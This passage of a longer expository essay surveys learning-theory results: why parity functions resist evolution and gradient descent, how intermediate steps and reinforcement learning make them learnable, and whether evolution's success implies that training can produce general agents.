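| SGD equals PAC learning | Batch size below 1/(8ρ), with a purpose-built network |
| SQ learning is weaker than PAC learning | No further conditions; parity functions are PAC-learnable but not SQ-learnable |

The order can reverse for particular systems, because real genomes and networks are not the best possible designs for each class. For example, a mutation scheme that includes the parity of all n variables among its variants can evolve that function in a single generation, but an ordinary ReLU network with random starting weights would need exponentially many steps of noisy gradient descent to learn it.

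## How intermediate steps make hard functions learnable

Evolution and gradient descent fail to learn long parity functions when all feedback is on the final response, but feedback on partial results can make these functions easy to learn.

### Evolution in stages

Valiant's theorem on conjunctions covers a single stage of evolution with one ideal function. Valiant suggests that biological evolution is a series of such stages, which he calls "evolvable target pursuit". In the first stage, some conjunctions and disjunctions might evolve because each is useful. Their outputs then act as extra variables for a second layer of functions, which can evolve in response to other ideal functions. This can continue for any number of stages and build circuits of any complexity, as long as each layer is beneficial on its own.

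Suppose the final target is the parity of 25 out of 50 variables. There are about 126 trillion such functions, and selection can't feasibly find the right one in a single stage. But suppose the environment first rewards a response to the parity of two of the 25 variables, then to the parity of that response and a third variable, and so on. Each stage's target is then the parity of two signals the organism already has. There are 1,225 possible pairs in the first stage and 2,628 in the 24th and last, for a total of about 45,000 across all stages, so mutation can try them all.

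This assumes that the environment makes each intermediate response useful until later responses depend on it. Otherwise, selection wouldn't remove mutations that destroy it. Valiant attributes the right sequence of targets to a "serendipitous combination of the environment and the outcomes of previous evolutionary stages". His theory doesn't estimate how often such sequences occur, so it explains how complex circuits can evolve but not why any particular one would. In the parity example, the environment could have rewarded any of more than a thousand pairs at each stage, and most sequences of rewards lead to some other function.

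Valiant also infers that organisms should be modular. If each stage can add only functions from limited classes, the organism will consist of many small parts with identifiable roles.

### Staircases and leaps

Gradient descent can also proceed in stages if the target itself contains the partial results. With parities written as products of inputs that are +1 or −1, compare the targets

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

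where the learner doesn't know which three of the d inputs matter. No single input or pair of inputs correlates with the first target, so the learner has to find all three at once. The second target correlates with x₁ alone. Once a network has picked up x₁, it can find x₂ through the term x₁x₂, and then x₃ through the last term.

In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) studied target functions in which every product of two or more variables is accompanied by the same product with one variable removed. They proved that a network can learn such functions in time polynomial in the number of inputs and terms. The network isn't designed around a learning algorithm, but the proof trains it one neuron at a time. In an experiment with 30 inputs and ordinary SGD, a standard five-layer network learned a ten-term staircase almost perfectly, fitting the shorter products before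 the longer ones. The same network made no progress when the target was only the product of the ten variables.

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) extended this to staircases with missing steps. For any ordering of the products in a target, we can count how many new variables each product introduces. The target's leap is the largest of these counts, under the ordering that makes that largest count as small as possible. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has a leap of 4, because the terms introduce one, two and four new variables in the order written, and no other order gives a smaller maximum.

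They conjecture that for targets that depend on a fixed number of inputs, SGD on an ordinary network takes about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, and leaving out constants, this gives:

| Target | Leap | SGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ | 4 | 1 million |
| Product of ten variables | 10 | 10¹⁸ |

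A network with random starting weights gets only a weak signal about products of many variables. If there are d inputs, the part of the gradient that points to the right ones for a product of k variables is of order d^(−(k−1)/2). With 100 inputs, that is about 1 for x₁ and 1/100 for x₁x₂x₃.

The conjecture allows exceptions for a negligible set of coefficients. The 2023 proof covers two-layer networks, normally distributed inputs, a particular class of targets and a modified form of SGD. An earlier paper, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), identified a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for two-layer networks to learn in about d steps, which corresponds to a leap of 1. In a simulation with 100 inputs, Abbe and colleagues trained a network on a sum of four products, with 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. The network learned them one after another, with long plateaus in between. The largest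 leap was 5, whereas the last product alone would have had a leap of 14.

The number of steps roughly matches a lower bound for correlational statistical query (CSQ) learning, so selection that depends only on correlations can't make large leaps in far fewer steps either.

### Showing the working

Intermediate results can also come from the training data. Suppose the task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, and the data also give the running parity after each bit:

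| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | odd | odd | even | odd | odd |

Each entry in the running parity depends only on the previous entry and the new bit. If only a hidden subset of the positions counts, the running parity flips only when a bit in that subset is 1, so the learner can check separately whether each position belongs to the subset. With 50 bits, it makes 50 yes-or-no decisions instead of choosing among 2⁵⁰ subsets.

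In language models, the intermediate steps are called a chain of thought or a scratchpad, and consist of tokens between the question and the answer. During training, the model predicts each step from the question and the correct earlier steps. In use, it has to continue from its own steps, which may be wrong. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that the chance of a wrong final answer is then at most the sum of the error rates of the separate steps. For example, 50 steps with an error rate of 0.1% each give a wrong answer at most 5% of the time.

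They also proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, can learn the parity of a hidden half of its input bits in a polynomial number of SGD steps if the training data include the parities of pairs, then of groups of four, and so on. Without these intermediate parities, full gradient descent needs exponentially many steps. In their experiment, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, easily learned the task for 32 bits when the data included the intermediate parities, but had learned nothing after more than two million steps when trained on answers alone.

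The same method works for every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, because such a function has a circuit with polynomially many simple gates, and the training data can list the output of each gate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions can't feasibly be learned from inputs and answers alone.

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that even linear predictors, which choose each token by a weighted sum of the earlier ones, can learn from data that includes intermediate steps. He points out that the difficulty remains, because someone has to provide those steps, and long sequences of them may be hard or impossible to get. He therefore proposes measuring a task's "length complexity", the number of intermediate tokens that a given type of predictor needs.

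Larger steps make a computation shorter but harder to learn. Computing the parity of 50 bits by combining two values at a time takes 49 steps, and there are 1,225 possible pairs of bits for the first step. Combining up to ten values at a time takes only 6 steps, but there are about 10 billion ways to choose ten bits out of 50.

In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) analyse separately how intermediate steps reduce the data and the computation needed for learning. They assume that one fixed rule generates every step, as in a language model. For some classes of rules, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the length of the chain if the learner sees only final answers, but at most logarithmically if it also sees the steps. For rules that compare a weighted sum of the last d bits with a threshold, about d² answers contain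 enough information to learn to predict the final output, however long the chain. But no feasible method can learn this from answers alone if certain shallow circuits are hard to learn, which would follow from the security of RSA encryption. When the steps are available, linear programming finds a suitable rule quickly, so their main benefit for these rules is to make learning computationally feasible.

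*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) examine whether learning a whole chain of thought takes more examples than learning a single next step.

Training on intermediate steps can greatly reduce the number of updates needed. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the parity of a hidden subset in a single gradient update when training provides the correct earlier steps. They chose one of the network's components to turn the average of two values into their parity, so training only had to find which positions to combine. When the network had to build on its own intermediate steps during training, it still needed only a logarithmic number of updates, but also required extra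 data to check those steps.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce useful steps itself. The reward usually depends on the final outcome, not on each intermediate token (*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026).

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, analysed a case in which pretraining supplies a few worked examples. The task is the parity of all d bits. A fraction p of the training sequences show the running parity, and the rest give only the answer. The network learns the working quickly but can't learn the bare answers in any reasonable time. It also reproduces the proportions in the data. It writes out correct working with probability p and otherwise guesses, so if p is 1/4, it is right

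1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 62.5%

of the time. If it always chooses the most likely next token, however, it skips the working whenever p is below 1/3, and then does no better than chance.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning they studied, the model generates answers and then trains on the correct ones. Worked answers are correct every time and guesses half the time, so the share of worked answers changes from p to

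p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p).

The odds of a worked answer double in each round, just as selection doubles the odds of a variant twice as fit as its rival. One round raises a share of 1/4 to 2/5, which is above the threshold. A share that starts at one in a million takes 19 rounds to pass it.

They proved that pretraining followed by this procedure learns parity in a polynomial number of steps, unless worked examples are exponentially rare. The theorem applies to a series of linear predictors, with a reward based on the working as well as the answer. In experiments with transformers, rewarding only the final answer usually worked too. With 50 bits and p = 1/4, a transformer still performed at chance after more than ten million pretraining sequences, but a short period of reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100%.

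Reinforcement learning failed when the model hadn't learned the intermediate steps in pretraining. In the hardest multiplication task, with seven-digit numbers and intermediate steps in 10% of the examples, the model didn't learn the steps in any of three runs, so there were no correct chains to reinforce. A pretrained Llama model with 3 billion weights did better on school mathematics. Only 5% of its fine-tuning examples included intermediate steps, but with reinforcement learning it soon matched and then overtook a model fine-tuned on fully worked solutions. Its later solutions looked different from the fine-tuning examples, and Tsilivis and colleagues think it was probably drawing on its original pretraining.

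*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows that a suitable mix of problems can replace worked examples. In the paper's task, the input describes two separate chains of n points each, and the model must name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. The model may write down intermediate points, but the reward depends only on the final answer.

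Suppose an untrained model makes the correct next move with probability 0.6 and otherwise jumps to a random point. It makes three correct moves in a row 22% of the time, but 50 in a row only about 8 times in a trillion. After a jump, it is equally likely to end up on either chain, so the reward is almost unrelated to whether its moves were good. The reward is therefore a useful training signal on short problems but provides practically no signal on long ones.

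The theorems make this precise for a simplified one-layer transformer that starts with a slight tendency to move forwards. If a fixed share of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end, the model learns to follow the chain in time proportional to n², and can then handle starting points at any distance. (The proof also assumes that the training set has no problems of medium length, but experiments suggest this assumption is unnecessary.) If every training problem needs at least a fixed fraction of n moves, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

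A test on a pretrained language model gave similar results. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on systems of arithmetic equations, and tested it on problems of difficulty 15:

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on only very simple problems also failed. In this setting, a curriculum designer needs problems of varying difficulty, their correct final answers and a model that already has some competence, but doesn't need to know how to solve the problems step by step.

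### When no one can supply the steps

None of these results makes long parity functions learnable from answers alone. The running parity of a hidden subset reveals which bits are in the subset, so only someone who already knows the subset can write down the running parity. Similarly, a network could learn to encrypt from examples that show every intermediate result of a cipher, but only someone with the key could produce those examples.

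A model's own attempts don't help with such a target either. If a model guesses the hidden subset and writes out its running parity, a nearly correct guess gets no more reward than a completely wrong one, so training has nothing to reinforce until the model guesses the exact subset. Reinforcement learning can double the frequency of a successful method in each round, but only after the model has produced that method at least once.

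Having most of the steps may not be enough if the earliest ones are missing. In 2021, Abbe and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on regular networks can't learn staircases that begin with a product of many variables. But a statistical query algorithm designed for these functions can learn them when the staircase reaches the product of all the inputs. It starts from that product and works downwards, removing one variable at a time.

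How much these limits matter in practice depends on which abilities break down into learnable steps, and on whether the environment, a curriculum, human text or the model's own attempts supply those steps. The theorems don't settle this for tasks outside their models. Wies and colleagues left open which tasks need intermediate steps, and whether a small, fixed number of them could make a hard task like parity learnable.

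## What a general agent is, and how selection can produce a learner

The theorems so far are about functions that map a present condition to a response. A general agent must also act over time, so that each action prepares for the next, and in unfamiliar surroundings it must discover facts that no earlier process could have built into it.

### Functions, policies and learners

A policy takes everything an agent has observed and done so far and returns its next action. A learner takes a set of examples and returns a new function, as the conjunction learner did with the picture book.

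Valiant's theorems don't directly cover agents or learners. In his model, the conditions an organism meets come from a distribution D regardless of what the organism does, whereas an agent's actions change the conditions it meets next. For example, a bird that flies south in autumn avoids the northern winter. Organisms in the model also can't learn, because each one keeps the same hypothesis all its life.

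Mathematically, though, a learner is also a function if each condition consists of a set of examples plus a new case to decide. The theorems then apply to it, but evolution has to produce a method of learning, and the genome need not contain any of the functions that the method later learns.

### Two definitions of a general agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define a machine's intelligence by how much reward it collects across all computable environments, meaning all those that a computer program could simulate. The score of a policy π is

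Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over the environments μ. V is the total reward that π can expect in μ, scaled to be at most 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore counts about a thousandth as much.

The definition is very general but hard to use. No program can compute K exactly, so building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Under these weights, an agent could in principle get most of the available score in very simple worlds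 and still be useless in ours.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. A goal is a sequence of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent counts as competent to depth n, with failure rate δ, if for every goal ψ of depth n or less

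P(the agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves ψ).

People usually take a general agent to be one that can pursue many goals in many environments, and each definition covers only half of this. Legg and Hutter's agent acts in many environments, but each comes with its own reward. Richens and colleagues describe an agent that can pursue any goal it is given, but only in one environment, which it must already know.

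### The world-model theorem

Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out how its environment behaves. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the state fully and doesn't act at random. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. For n > 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

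√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often a push opens a sticky door. We ask the agent to raise one hand and then push the door 20 times. It succeeds if it raised its left hand and the door opens at most k times, or if it raised its right hand and the door opens more than k times. If the door opens 30% of the time, the best agent raises its right hand for every k up to 5 and its left hand from 6 onwards, so we can recover the 30% from the switch at 6 out of 20.

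Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, its policy puts no useful bound on any of the probabilities.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the average error in the recovered probabilities was low and fell roughly as 1/√n. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved a version that requires only good average performance over a set of such bets, but its bound on the error never falls below the average failure rate, however deep the goals. This version also allows agents that randomise. Nayebi also shows that to predict a partially observed environment well, an agent needs a memory that distinguishes histories with different likely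 futures.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to partially observable environments and to randomising agents with a failure rate below one half. For agents that don't randomise, goals with just two alternatives are enough, and the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

The extension to partly visible environments is weaker than it looks because its goals have no deadline and refer to real states, which the agent may be unable to see. Once the agent has placed its bet, it can therefore act optimally by moving at random, and it may succeed without noticing. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

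The term "world model" has several meanings, a problem noted in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). Here, having one means only that the agent's behaviour encodes the probabilities. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses these probabilities to plan, and the agent doesn't have to know what causes what within a single state. They compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have an approximate causal model. Adapting to new environments thus takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

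The theorem holds however the agent came about, so it gives no reason to expect evolution, gradient descent or any other process to find one. If anything, it implies an obstacle to finding one. Suppose a lock has 50 switches and opens only when an odd number of the switches in a hidden set of 25 are on. Each setting of the switches has a certain outcome, so the error bound is zero, and the policy of any agent competent in this environment determines the hidden set exactly. Any process that produces such an agent must therefore be able to find the hidden set.

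But the agent has to bet with its first action, before it can experiment, so a newcomer who could work out the lock in an hour would fail this test. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) treats a case closer to the newcomer's. There, the agent observes only its own trajectory, and any knowledge of the world has to be in its memory, which it must fill by learning.

### Outer and inner loops

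The process that shapes a learner is called the outer loop, and the learner's own learning is the inner loop. In animals, the outer loop is evolution, which changes genomes over many generations, and the inner loop is learning from experience, which changes each nervous system within a lifetime. Steven Byrnes holds that evolution is mostly designing the inner loop (answer to CuriousApe11's LessWrong question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, 2023). In language models, training is the outer loop, and the inner loop is whatever the trained network learns, with its weights fixed, from its context window, the text it can take in at once.

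The inner loop of learning can affect the outer loop of evolution even if organisms never pass on what they learn. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated this with a simulation of the Baldwin effect, an idea from the 1890s. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) wiring patterns, the one with all 20 connections present, brought any benefit. Each connection had a gene, which could be 1 (present), 0 (absent) or ? (left to learning). In each trial, an organism set its undecided connections at random, and it kept the right pattern if it found it.

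*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes the simulation. Each generation had 1,000 organisms with 1,000 trials each, and those that succeeded earlier were more likely to become parents. At the start, half of all genes were undecided (?), a quarter were correct (1) and a quarter were wrong (0). By about generation 20, the wrong allele had disappeared, and the population then stayed at about 55% correct and 45% undecided genes. Without learning, evolution never solved the problem.

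Learning helps because it rewards genomes that are partly right. At the starting frequencies, about three genomes in 1,000 contain no 0, and roughly one organism in 1,800 finds the right pattern during its life. Among organisms that have random genes and can't learn, one in a million has the right pattern. A thousand trials therefore raise the success rate nearly 600-fold, which fits Hinton and Nowlan's remark that a learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as a new organism.

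Hinton and Nowlan explain the remaining undecided genes by weak selection, since an organism with only a few undecided connections soon guesses them. This seems right for the last few genes, but 45% of the 20 genes, or nine, remained undecided. Guessing nine connections takes about 500 tries on average, so it is less clear why selection stopped there.

Learning reduces the number of organisms needed in the experiment, but not the number of guesses. Twenty generations could make up to 20 million guesses, far more than the number of possible patterns. Random guessing also scales poorly. With 60 connections, 1,000 guesses would still cover only about ten undecided connections, and the genome would have to get the other fifty right by luck. Hinton and Nowlan call their example extreme and unrealistic, and concede that the effect is of little interest to biologists who think natural fitness landscapes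 already have gentle slopes.

### Learning what selection cannot find

A learner better than a random guesser could do much more, because it can use individual experiences, whereas selection acts only on their combined effect.

Hidden parities are a good test of whether selection can favor a learner. Suppose there are 50 variables, and the best response depends on whether an odd number of those in a hidden subset are on. Any genome that specifies a wrong subset scores 0. An organism could instead remember its first 60 experiences and solve the resulting linear equations. It would guess while collecting them and almost certainly be right afterward, so over 1,000 experiences it would score about 0.94. Even a small sample is enough for selection to favor this organism over one that scores 0. It would also keep its advantage if the hidden subset changed every generation, which would make a built-in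 answer worthless.

The limits on what can evolve don't apply to what evolved organisms can learn. This is consistent with the theorem that parities can't evolve, because the genome never comes to contain the hidden subset. But the organism must find out soon after each response whether the response was right, and organisms in Valiant's model never find this out. Hinton and Nowlan note that their organisms must also recognise success, and that this ability must evolve before learning can guide evolution.

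The limits on PAC learning still apply to the inner loop, because the organism is a feasible process that works from examples. It can't learn a secure cipher from examples alone, however good a learner evolution has made it.

### Can the solver itself evolve?

The argument so far assumes that some organism already has the equation solver, but whether selection could produce one is an open question. Valiant's definition doesn't settle it, because the solver belongs to some classes that can evolve, such as the class containing only the solver, and, under standard cryptographic assumptions, to others that can't, such as the class of all polynomial-size circuits. As *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* points out, any proof that one fixed target is hard to learn has to be about a particular algorithm and model.

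A half-finished solver may well do no better than chance. Whether selection can produce a complete one therefore depends largely on whether a series of simpler abilities, each useful when it appears, leads to it, as in Valiant's account of evolution in stages. People can find a hidden parity with pencil and paper, so selection has produced creatures that can learn something selection can't. But they use a method that mathematicians worked out and passed on, so they are evidence that general learners can evolve, not that an equation solver can.

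### Networks that learn in context

Researchers can test the same step in machines by training a network on many small learning problems and checking whether it can learn a new function from examples in its context window. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), trained transformers learned linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees this way. They learned unfamiliar trees of depth 4 from about 100 examples, and two standard tree-learning methods performed far worse with the same number.

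In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues tested the network on the function classes that learning theorists study. Every training sequence used a new function, and there are over 22 trillion conjunctions of 28 variables, so the network couldn't have memorised them. The table gives the accuracy on the last example of a sequence. For comparison, it includes a rule that copies the answer from the most similar earlier example, and a separate network trained by gradient descent on only the examples in that sequence.

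| Class | Examples | Copying the nearest | Separate network | Transformer in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions of 28 variables | 70 | 81% | 94% | 100% |
| Three conjunctions joined by "or", 28 variables | 100 | 80% | 91% | 95% |
| Parity of 2 variables out of 10 | 140 | 82% | 100% | 54% |
| Parity of 3 variables out of 20 | 140 | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Parity of any subset of 20 | 140 | 49% | 51% | 51% |

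Training produced an excellent learner of conjunctions but no learner of parities, although 140 examples are more than enough to learn parities by Gaussian elimination. The gradients fell almost to zero soon after training began. This is direct evidence that the open step can fail. In the table, simple copying already does well on parities of two variables, so a path to a parity learner might start there, but copying doesn't help with long parities.

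Some changes to the setup avoid this failure. The same kind of transformer learned short parities perfectly when each sequence began with examples chosen to identify the hidden subset. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) reports that networks combining transformers with Mamba, a different design for processing sequences, succeeded with ordinary examples. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025), a standard transformer learned to find hidden subsets in context when its training included chains of thought. The number of different parities it needed in training grew only in proportion to d log d, where d is the number of variables. For d = 15 that is about 40, up to a constant factor, while there are 6,435 subsets of size 7 alone. The outer loop therefore found a parity learner when it had intermediate steps to learn from, although only for small problems.

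For another class of functions, the inner learner can provably pass a limit on learning from correlations. In a single-index model, the output is a nonlinear function of one weighted sum of the d inputs. According to *Learning single-index models with neural networks*, a CSQ learner with polynomial computing time needs about d^(k/2) examples, where k measures how complicated the simplest detectable part of the nonlinear function is. An SQ learner needs only about d, because it can first transform the outputs, for instance by squaring them, to expose a simpler part. With 100 inputs and k = 4, ignoring constants, the CSQ learner needs 10,000 examples and the SQ learner needs 100. *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* proves that transformers trained with gradients can learn such functions in context from fewer examples than the CSQ bound allows. Softmax attention,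 the operation by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens, transforms the outputs in a suitable way. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) gets a similar result by also letting the network adjust some of its weights to each new task.

The outer loop can also supply knowledge that makes the inner loop's task easier. *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (2024) proves that if all the weighted sums in training lie in a small r-dimensional space, a pretrained transformer can learn a new one from a number of examples that depends on r rather than d. A method that is given only the new examples has to search all d dimensions.

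The network's design, which training doesn't change, also affects what the inner loop can learn. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) finds that networks that can work out which weighted sum of the inputs matters typically need fewer training sequences than networks that rely on a fixed set of nonlinear features. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer without the softmax step. This transformer learns only the linear part of a nonlinear function, and the rest affects its predictions as random noise would.

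## The argument that training can succeed because evolution did

Training sometimes finds a general method of learning and sometimes misses one, and theory rarely predicts which. Evolution did find general agents, so people who expect training to find them too often argue from its example. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Evolution produced general agents.
2. It did so with feasible resources and without extraordinary luck.
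3. Gradient-based training is at least as powerful as evolution.
4. Engineers can supply the environment or data that such training needs.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. In the first, evolution's success shows that workable designs for intelligence can't be too hard to find, and engineers may look for them by any method. In the second, engineers rerun an evolutionary search on fast computers. Training by gradient descent falls somewhere between the two, because it is an automated search but works differently from natural selection.

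Few people dispute that evolution produced general agents. Humans pursue a wide range of goals and live in places as unlike the savannah as Antarctica and low Earth orbit. But they rely heavily on culture to do this. Humans evolved the ability to learn, but most of what they know comes from thousands of generations of other people.

### How much luck evolution needed

Human-level intelligence might develop on most planets with life, or it might take so much luck that it develops on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom point out that in both cases, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced it. Because of this observation selection effect, we may learn nothing from our existence about how hard we were to produce. Guerzhoy also left extraordinary luck as the explanation for our existence open to anyone who thinks no feasible process could produce human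 beings.

Whether our existence is evidence depends on how one should reason from the fact that one exists, which is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms on heads, but only one person in a hundred is on tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so the two factors cancel and heads and tails end up equally likely.

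If the self-indication assumption (SIA) is right, the objection that evolution produced intelligence by luck loses almost all its force. A universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us, and the factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ outweighs almost any contrary evidence. But SIA also implies that anyone who gives the slightest credence to a world with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that they live in one. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our existence is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, so the case against luck has to come from the details of evolutionary history.

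The best of these details is convergent evolution. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses went on to evolve memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, as do elephants. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find such abilities among their own ancestors, but it doesn't guarantee that other lineages will have them. So the step from primitive nervous systems to fairly clever animals probably did not require extraordinary luck.

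This leaves room for luck before and after that step. In his slides, Shulman lists three readings of the animal evidence: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, it is a hard step up from crows and octopuses, or the common ancestor happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. Nervous systems like ours evolved only once, so we can't compare that ancestor with others. The absence of other human-level species also doesn't show that the last step was hard, since humans took over the niche and wiped out many of the competitors.

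The timing of evolution also helps. Suppose someone has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. A lock that takes ten hours on average and a lock that takes a million years will look alike, because in every success each took less than an hour. The same goes for "hard steps" in evolution, those that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If n such steps all happened in time, the chance that they were finished within a fraction x of the available time is

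xⁿ.

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have had 1.1 billion habitable years left, so x is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, the chance of a planet finishing this early would be 21%. With a hundred, it would be about three in ten billion. Evolution therefore can't have depended on a long series of hard steps. It may still have depended on a few, and the model puts no limit on how unlikely each was.

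The physicist Brandon Carter used the same timing to argue that intelligence is rare. There is no obvious reason for the typical time it takes to evolve to be close to the lifetime of a planet, so it is more likely to be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, it would be odd that we evolved so late. It is therefore probably far longer, which means that intelligence never evolves on most planets.

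If intelligence evolved partly by luck, it matters for AI which steps were lucky. Engineers don't need to reinvent cells or metabolism, so a fluke there would be no obstacle, but a fluke in the design of the first nervous systems might be. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways in which evolving intelligence could have been extremely hard, which seems right.

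### What evolution's search would cost

Even if evolution needed no special luck, its search could be "feasible" in Valiant's sense, meaning polynomial, and still require far more computation than anyone could supply. Human evolution is also a single case at a single problem size, so it fits a small polynomial, a large one or an exponential equally well.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore estimated the cost directly. They assumed that the insects alive at any time have about 10²⁴ neurons between them, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals. Over a billion years, 10²⁵ neurons run for about 3 × 10⁴¹ neuron-seconds. The cost of simulating them depends on how much detail matters:

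| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| High-level abstraction, at its cheapest | 1 | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neuron with many compartments | about 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

They say a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to finish in a year, though their own inputs put the lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest computer at the time ran at 10¹⁶, and they judged that a century of progress at the usual rate wouldn't close the gap.

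Engineers could use less computation than a straight rerun of evolution would need. Much of natural selection acted on things like immune systems, and it often worked against larger brains because they use more energy. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, and that nobody could say which. But their figures leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which evolution didn't have to simulate.

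Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known later estimate in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She calculated that all of animal evolution took about 10⁴¹ operations, and used this as one of several estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She gave it about 10% of the weight, and the other estimates were much lower. Combined, the estimates gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

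No training run has come close to testing Cotra's evolution figure as an upper limit. The largest runs that outsiders had estimated by 2025 used a few times 10²⁶ operations, less than a hundred-trillionth of her total, and they already produced models that could program, hold conversations and solve hard mathematics problems. For abilities like these, the amount of computation evolution used was a very poor guide to the amount training would need. The gap doesn't measure how much more efficient gradient descent is than natural selection, because these models learned from text written by humans, who are themselves products of evolution.

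### What the theorems say about power

A theorem shows that SGD, given a purpose-built network, can learn every class that evolution can. This supports the premise that gradient descent is at least as powerful as evolution, but less strongly than one might hope.

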